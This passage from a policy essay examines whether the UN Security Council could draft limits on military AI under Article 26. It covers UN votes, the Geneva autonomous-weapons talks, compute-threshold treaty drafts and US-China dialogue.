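China's general support for regulation does not mean it would accept limits on its own models. Fu Cong also wanted governments to give development and security equal weight, and China risks little by supporting regulation while the United States is certain to refuse. China could also gain influence in a UN process, because developing countries have most of the votes and many of them want access to the technology and see China as a supplier.

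Russia took a third position, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for Xinhua's Chinese service. Its deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but he thought each state should choose its own controls. He wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, consensus-based and between governments. A consensus rule would give Russia a veto even in forums where it has none now, and talks between governments would leave less room for the companies and scientists who had just briefed the Council.

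The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the meeting that governments could not leave the protection of their people to private companies. He proposed rigorous testing of frontier models, more visibility for governments into what companies are doing, and better defences against misuse (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He supported a single set of global principles and standards but did not propose that the Council write them. He pointed to the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, as a place to make progress.

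Barrot went furthest of the five. He urged states to draw up rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism for governing AI. But he could as easily have meant the Assembly and its new bodies as the Council, and France has been more cautious about weapons than about AI in general.

### The General Assembly's votes

In the General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. In December 2025 the Assembly passed two resolutions on military AI. The votes against them are better evidence than the permanent members' speeches of what those members would accept.

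In the first resolution, on AI in the military domain, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, planned for June 2026. States were to share their views on a report by the Secretary-General, proposals for new norms and what to do next, but had no mandate to negotiate. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on the subject a year earlier, under the Biden administration. Since the exchanges could not bind anyone, it was evidently objecting to the process itself.

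In the second resolution, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. China was the only permanent member that did not.

These votes seem inconsistent with earlier promises. In 2022 the American, British and French governments declared that they would keep humans involved in every action critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. But the Assembly's demand covered whole systems, from warning satellites to communications links, and a government might accept human control over launch while wanting software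 to run much of the rest. Nuclear powers also tend to oppose Assembly resolutions on how they should manage their arsenals, whatever the content, so a government may observe a limit on its nuclear forces and still refuse to let other states impose it.

Support for action on autonomous weapons is wider. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The second, a year later, passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The campaign group Human Rights Watch explained in *Killer Robots* (2024) that the second resolution provided for consultations open to all states but did not start treaty negotiations, because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them.

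In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. Support was almost as high as in 2024, although the request was much more ambitious. The full Assembly normally holds a final vote on the committee's resolutions in December. States that vote for negotiations do not commit themselves to signing the resulting instrument.

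### The weapons convention in Geneva

The most direct negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which to join. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a new protocol, and they last adopted one in 2003.

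Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. They wanted states to agree on the treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relied on The Guardian. More than a hundred states at the conference wanted new law, while others thought the existing laws of war were enough.

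Russia led the resistance. Its procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled early in the week, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported, and diplomats accused its delegation of deliberately delaying the talks. They said the American delegates were looking for a compromise, but the United States did not want a commitment to binding rules either and had proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered that governments can negotiate whole treaties in 15 months.

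The two governments had already worked in the same direction that September. At talks in Geneva, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft UN document and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement was much more specific than "human control", a phrase every permanent member can endorse because each can define it differently.

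The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker mandate. Government experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty will pass without agreement on whether to have one.

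Nakamitsu has a point, because governments had previously agreed only to discuss the elements of an instrument, and they now have a mandate to write one by a set date. But the consensus rule still applies at every stage, so in 2028 Russia or any other party can refuse the text, its legal status or both. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed out that the likely result under that rule is a low common denominator. Many states are also not parties to the convention, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several of them.

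Of the other three permanent members, China was open to a new binding protocol, while France and the United Kingdom preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report also based on The Guardian. But China has for years proposed a narrow ban, covering weapons that nobody can switch off once they are running and that can change their own behaviour beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban without giving up much.

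The table sets the permanent members' general statements on AI beside what they did about weapons.

| Permanent member | Regulation of AI, September 2026 | Assembly demand on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Binding rules on autonomous weapons, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Wants stronger regulatory frameworks | Did not vote against | Open to a new protocol |
| France | Wants common rules within the UN | Voted against | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
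| Russia | Wants each state to set its own controls | Voted against | Led the opposition |
| United Kingdom | Wants global principles and standards | Voted against | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| United States | Rejects global governance | Voted against | Unwilling to commit |

France and the United Kingdom support international rules for AI in general but have resisted binding rules for AI weapons, the area Article 26 most clearly covers. One reason may be that frontier models are mostly American and Chinese, so global standards would mostly affect foreign companies, while France and the United Kingdom are both developing AI for their own armed forces.

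### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also started to deal with each other directly on AI. On 25 September 2026, two days after Kratsios and Fu Cong disagreed in the Council, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios reported that the Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

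The timing helps explain the American position in the Council. The Trump administration was willing to discuss dangerous AI with its main competitor, but not to give other states or a UN body a say. A bilateral channel is also better suited to urgent incidents. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, officials would need to establish within hours that nobody had ordered an attack, and a Security Council vote would not help them do that. But the channel is only for handling incidents, and neither government has announced any limit on what it may build.

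Trump and Xi discussed autonomous weapons when they met at the Asia-Pacific summit in November. American delegates told the review conference in Geneva that the two leaders had talked about the need for human control over such weapons, but the delegates then declined to support a binding treaty that would require it.

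## Could the Council draw up a plan limiting AI, and should it?

The Security Council could, with nine votes and no change to the Charter, set up a body to draft a plan on military AI. No one appears to have published a proposal for it to do this under Article 26, and the closest proposals would give the Council a different role or replace it.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a ban on the largest AI systems. Governments would have to warn the Security Council about anyone they suspected of building dangerous AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already warns it about nuclear matters. The treaty and a new agency, however, would set the rules. The Global Governance Forum's *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter* includes a roadmap for disarmament that covers autonomous weapons and invokes the present Charter's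 promise to regulate arms, but the Forum wants governments to adopt a new Charter first.

In April 2025, three Council members, Greece, France and South Korea, organised an "Arria-formula" meeting, an informal gathering that takes no decisions. According to the United Nations, they asked how the UN and the Council could respond to military AI through regulation, non-proliferation and steps to stop its diversion. No government is known to have followed this up by asking for a plan under Article 26. The few recent writers who want to revive the article have mostly had nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in mind.

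A plan for AI is therefore hypothetical, but the UN's own history and the draft treaties supply most of the details.

### Setting up the drafting

A sponsor would begin with a resolution creating a commission on military AI. The Military Staff Committee could draft the plan instead, but its officers work mainly on peacekeeping, so the 1947 commission of delegates from the Council's members is a better model. The sponsor could also give seats to India, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine, which all develop military AI, just as the atomic commission of 1946 gave Canada a seat because of its wartime work. A text written without them would miss much of what armies are doing with AI.

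The 1947 commission had three months to make its proposals and never finished, so a deadline of a year or two would be more realistic. The resolution should ask for separate texts on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and the training of large models. In a single text, a government that objected to limits on training would have to veto the nuclear rule too. The Committee could comment on each draft and record every delegation's disagreements.

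Nine votes would probably be enough to create the commission, and they may be within reach. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, reported in October 2026 that Greece, Latvia and eight other members had announced the Council's informal expert group on technology. However, joining an informal group commits those ten governments to much less than voting for an arms commission would.

The commission's finished texts would go back to the Council, where any permanent member could veto them. Those that passed would go to all 193 UN members. Each text should come with a model declaration in which a government accepts the limits as legally binding and promises this to every other state that accepts them. The declaration needs both features because judges ruled in 1986 that Nicaragua's promises were political and owed only to a regional organisation.

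A government might accept a limit only if its rivals did. The drafters could allow for this by listing the states that must accept the plan before it takes effect, but the list would have to be short. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

### A human decision to use nuclear weapons

The easiest text would contain one rule, that only a person may decide to use a nuclear weapon. Software could still sort warning data and carry messages, but not order a launch. Xinhua reported that Guterres again told the Council in November 2026 that humans alone must make this decision.

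The vote would depend on the exact wording. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 demanded human control over whole nuclear command and communications systems, and four permanent members voted against it. According to CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), the text came from Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons. A rule that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons would require less of the nuclear powers, and every permanent member except Russia has already promised at least that much.

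The rule would cover every nuclear-armed state only if India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also accepted it. It would still be worth having without them, because the five permanent members own more than nine-tenths of the world's warheads.

No inspector could check the rule directly, because launch systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets and the software could be changed after a foreign expert had read it. The plan could instead require each state to describe the steps between a warning and a launch, and to say which of them a person takes. Officers from different states could then question each other about the descriptions at regular meetings. These measures would expose misunderstandings, but a state could probably still lie without being caught.

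Most leaders have their own reason to follow such a rule, since they do not want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might think differently. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker. By most accounts the crew still had the final decision, so Perimeter would comply with the rule, but a fully automatic version would not. The drafters would have to write this distinction into the rule, or each government would declare its own backup system lawful.

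They would also have to define what counts as a decision, because an officer who has ninety seconds and no way to check a recommendation is hardly making one.

Even so, the nuclear rule has the best prospects of the three texts. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, identifies AI in nuclear command as an area where prohibitions appear to be gaining support.

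### Testing and reporting for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a harder subject because armies are already using them, but the talks in Geneva have produced plenty of material that a drafter could use. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the final report of the UN's expert group sets out "elements for an instrument". A News reported that the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

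If the Council's commission copied those bans, it would only move the Geneva dispute to New York. It could instead begin with rules on testing and reporting. Each state that accepted the text would test an autonomous weapon before using it, in conditions like those its army expected. Each would also tell the other parties which kinds of weapon it had and report serious failures, such as an attack on a bus that the software mistook for an army lorry. Part of this is already law for many states, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to examine whether a new weapon would break international law, though few of them publish the results.

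Governments would have to agree on how much testing is enough. Suppose they decided that a weapon may attack the wrong target no more than once in a thousand attacks. An army that runs *n* trials without an error can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, so it would need about 3,000 error-free trials. Trials in a desert reveal little about how a weapon would perform in a city, and a major software update could invalidate earlier results. An army might do this much testing for an expensive missile, but probably not for a cheap drone whose software changes every few weeks. A limit of one error in fifty attacks would require only 150 trials, but few governments would want to defend it in public.

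Checking compliance would depend mostly on what states declared. An inspector can count drones but cannot tell from the outside whether a pilot or a program chooses their targets, and a software update can change that overnight. Parties could invite each other's officers to watch tests and agree to keep the weapons' electronic logs so that investigators could examine them after an accident. Many governments do not regularly send data even to the UN's arms register, which involves simpler reporting.

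The text would have little effect unless the countries that use these weapons most agreed to it, and two of them, Russia and Ukraine, have been at war with each other. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. Ukraine could hardly publish its tests without helping the Russian army defend itself, so the text would need an exception for wartime secrecy, which many other governments would then use.

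Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations in Geneva would not accept the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, and that the conference settled on "develop". The objectors' real concern was where the talks would lead, so they would not be reassured by Article 26, which gives the Council the duty of "formulating" plans, even though that word commits states to no more than "develop" does.

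A less binding text might work better. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a SIPRI researcher argues that governments have options besides a binding treaty or nothing, including political commitments and continuing dialogue. The Council could let governments accept the testing rules first as a political commitment and later as law.

Moving the subject from Geneva to the Council would cut the number of states that can each block a text from 128 to five. But two of those five, Russia and the United States, opposed binding rules in Geneva.

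### Large training runs

The text on training large models would be the hardest to agree on and to fit under the word "armaments". It is also the text for which draft treaties offer the most detailed numbers. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

Miotti wrote his draft in 2023 while working at Conjecture, an AI company. The other detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The table compares the two drafts and gives a rough estimate of how long sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take to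 reach each threshold.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²¹ | No special rule | No approval or monitoring | Up to a day and a half |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | Developers must show that they follow safeguards | No approval or monitoring | Up to two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers must show that they follow safeguards | Approval and monitoring | Up to four years |
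| Above 10²⁴ | Ban on building, possessing or using the system | Ban on new training | More than four years |

The estimates assume that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages half that speed. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of at most 16 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Both bans would start well below the frontier. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

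Scher and colleagues' draft would let people go on using today's AI, but Miotti's would have states prohibit even possession of a system above the threshold. To enforce that, police would have to search private computers all over the world for copies of models such as DeepSeek's R1, which was released for anyone to download. No government could do this. Miotti's definition of FLOP also counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train large models with shorter numbers, which are faster to process, so a company could claim that almost none of its work counted towards the limit.

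Scher and colleagues explain how compliance would be checked in more detail than Miotti, who relies on states to report large concentrations of chips and leaves the rules for outside investigators to later talks. Under their proposed agreement, governments would first find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The inspectors would need continuing physical access until engineers could build tamper-resistant controls into the chips.

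A low threshold makes cheating cheap and easy to hide, however. On the same assumptions, about 250 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in three months. They would cost about $8 million and fit in one room. Breaking a ban that starts at 10²⁶ would take 25,000 chips running for three months, in a building that uses as much electricity as a small town. The higher limit would therefore be easier to enforce, but it might miss dangerous models within a few years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

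A misplaced threshold would do much less harm in a duty to report large training runs than in a ban. Governments could require developers to declare any run above 10²⁴ operations, along with its purpose, site and safety test results, but developers would not need permission to proceed. The European Union already makes developers notify it about general-purpose models above 10²⁵. States could check the declarations against chip sales and electricity use, and consider a cap only once they knew from several years of reports how many runs it would affect.

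A reporting requirement would also stay closer to Article 26, which covers commercial training only if limits on weapons would fail without including it. The drafters could require reports only on training runs that armed forces carry out or pay for. But a company could then train a model for ordinary customers and sell it to an army a month later without reporting the run, which is the best argument for requiring reports from everyone above the threshold.

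The United States and China would have to accept any text on training, because most frontier models come from their companies. Another difficulty is that factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, so the Council cannot submit a plan to its government, and China would object if anyone tried. The system would have to rely on the states that supply the chip designs and manufacturing equipment, mainly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

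The thresholds would need frequent revision. Miotti's draft provides for a yearly conference to review them, and he expected the parties to lower them as methods improved. If every change to an Article 26 plan needed a new Council vote and acceptance by each state, the limit would soon be out of date. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, two-thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds the rest. A plan could copy this rule, but governments would have to agree in advance to limits they had not yet seen.

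Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. The Council should not begin with a cap on training, which has the weakest legal basis and would probably face the strongest opposition. The reporting duty is more defensible, though the United States has rejected even general moves towards global governance of AI.

### Reasons to use the Council

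The main attraction of Article 26 is that the mandate already exists. Chesterman writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious new institutions on AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. The Council could set up a commission without a Charter amendment or a new treaty, and the commission could start with diplomats and officers who already work in New York.

Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said before the November debate that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. That division is sensible for AI in general, but the Charter gives the Council the duty to plan limits on weapons.

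A plan would also reach countries that other efforts have left out. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. An Article 26 plan would go to all of those hundred or so states, and each could accept or refuse it. They would have little say in its contents unless the commission consulted them early.

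The best reason to think a veto is not certain is that states are free to refuse a plan. A permanent member could let one go out and then decline it, so approving a plan commits it to less than signing a treaty would. The voting record is discouraging, since in December 2025 the United States opposed non-binding exchanges on military AI. But the US position can change quickly. It had not opposed the Assembly's first resolution on the subject a year earlier. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against.

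### Objections and replies

The permanent members develop military AI themselves and could veto any limit on it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation expects them to resist regulation for that reason. Other bodies would also largely depend on their cooperation to limit compute and nuclear command, because a few states have nearly all the capacity. Those bodies could do more without them about cheap autonomous weapons, which dozens of armies can buy or make. In 1997 other governments banned anti-personnel mines without China, Russia or the United States, and most of the world joined, although several of Russia's neighbours have recently left. The Council could not have started a ban without those three, because each can veto its decisions.

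Chesterman mainly criticizes plans for governing AI for neglecting power. A small number of companies decide what frontier models to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, and an Article 26 plan would not be addressed to them. But he also notes that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, supplies and the companies themselves. Governments that accepted the plan would then regulate their own firms, as they already do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit commercial factories. Companies may know more than the officials who supervise them, but national regulators have that problem too.

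The Military Staff Committee lacks the knowledge to write rules for AI. Chesterman called the committee "a curiosity" in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). A separate commission could hire engineers or borrow them from national testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The UN's scientific panel on AI could explain how general-purpose models work, but governments have confined it to non-military questions. Money and a good appointments process could close the gap, provided that members trusted experts on loan from their rivals.

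The complaint that the Council is unrepresentative is harder to answer. Its fifteen members would write limits for 193 states, and the five with vetoes could make sure the limits suited them. A ban on new training above 10²⁴ operations, for example, would let American and Chinese companies keep their existing larger models, while countries without such models could never build them. Supporters can reply that every state may refuse the plan, and that the drafters could open the commission's meetings and promise something in return. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and Miotti's treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI. These offers would help, but they would also make poorer countries depend on the goodwill of the states with the models, which many of them already fear.

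Diplomats also work more slowly than AI developers. The Global Governance Forum decided against a separate protocol on technology because it would risk "being obsolete almost on arrival". This is a strong argument against putting compute thresholds in a document that fifteen governments must agree on and others must ratify. It is a weak argument against the nuclear rule, which would make as much sense in twenty years as now. The Forum also included autonomous weapons in its roadmap because it thinks the principles of disarmament change little. The drafters could put lasting rules in the main text and numerical limits in a technical annex.

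Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, told the Council that governments must be a step ahead of the risks, according to the Latvian news site Mixnews. He wanted developers to test models before releasing them, outsiders to evaluate them, and governments to share information about incidents. None of these measures requires predicting how capable next year's models will be.

On balance the objections defeat a comprehensive plan, but they leave room for the nuclear rule and for testing and reporting.

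### A treaty, an agency or a US–China deal

Most governments that want limits on autonomous weapons would do better with a treaty. The 163 states that voted for negotiations in October 2026 could take the subject to the General Assembly, as the sponsors of the arms trade treaty did, and adopt a text there even if a few states, including permanent members of the Council, objected. The states that make the most advanced weapons might stay out, but a widely accepted treaty would still affect what their allies would buy and what companies would sell. An Article 26 plan would be better only if the permanent members wanted it, and in that case they could also join the treaty.

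A new AI agency could employ inspectors for decades, which neither a treaty conference nor the Council can do well. Under Miotti's draft, the parties would negotiate the creation of an agency to verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and research how to control powerful systems. This would take longer than setting up a commission. Chesterman argues that major institutions follow crises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even after the bombings, governments took twelve years to establish that agency. He noted that worries about cybersecurity were beginning to change attitudes in mid-2026, after Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview, but governments have not yet agreed to found an AI agency.

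Limits on frontier AI depend most on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. They want a small executive council, with only the two countries as members at first, that could change the rules quickly and press other countries to join, using sanctions if necessary. The two governments could agree faster than the Security Council's fifteen members, and each would have its own ways to check on the other. But other states would be expected to obey rules they had no part in writing.

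The two routes could work together. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments amended the text, and the General Assembly endorsed it the following year. If the United States and China agreed on rules for reporting large AI training runs, the Council could submit their text to all UN members as a plan under Article 26. This would help extend the agreement to other countries, but the two governments would have to reach it themselves.

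### Smaller requests

The Council could start with smaller steps than a plan. Any member can hold another Arria-formula meeting, this time on Article 26, without a vote. Members could also ask the Secretary-General for a report. He has already collected governments' views on military AI for the Assembly, so a narrower report would be more useful, covering which existing proposals could become part of a plan, how states could check compliance, and which governments would need to accept them. Nine votes would probably be enough to request the report, and no government would have to reveal anything about its weapons.

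The new expert group could also draft standards for testing autonomous weapons and reporting accidents. Security Council Report (2026) says the question is now less whether technology belongs on the Council's agenda than how members can deal with it consistently, and it wants the work to complement talks elsewhere. But the Stimson Center found that UN members still disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, and El Balad reported that Russia has reservations about a broad one. A formal mandate for the group would meet that resistance at once. The ten governments behind the group could instead ask it informally to draft the standards, then offer the result to the Geneva talks.

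The Military Staff Committee could also help with one narrow point. Officers from the five largest nuclear powers meet there about every two weeks. The Council could ask each delegation to state in writing what its government means by a human decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Committee could forward the five answers unchanged, as it did with its disagreements in April 1947. If the answers were close, the commission would have its first text. If a government refused to answer, the other members would at least know which one.

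The Center on International Cooperation expects progress to be less contested on using AI in the Council's own work, such as peacekeeping, which members discussed informally on 2 September 2026. It also argues that the Council's debates help form customary law by repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control". That seems optimistic while four permanent members vote against such language in the Assembly, because a state that consistently objects to a customary rule can usually avoid being bound by it.

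Greece, one of the expert group's two founders, leaves the Council on 31 December 2026. Latvia stays for another year but would have to find new partners among the incoming members before it could ask for a report or a mandate.
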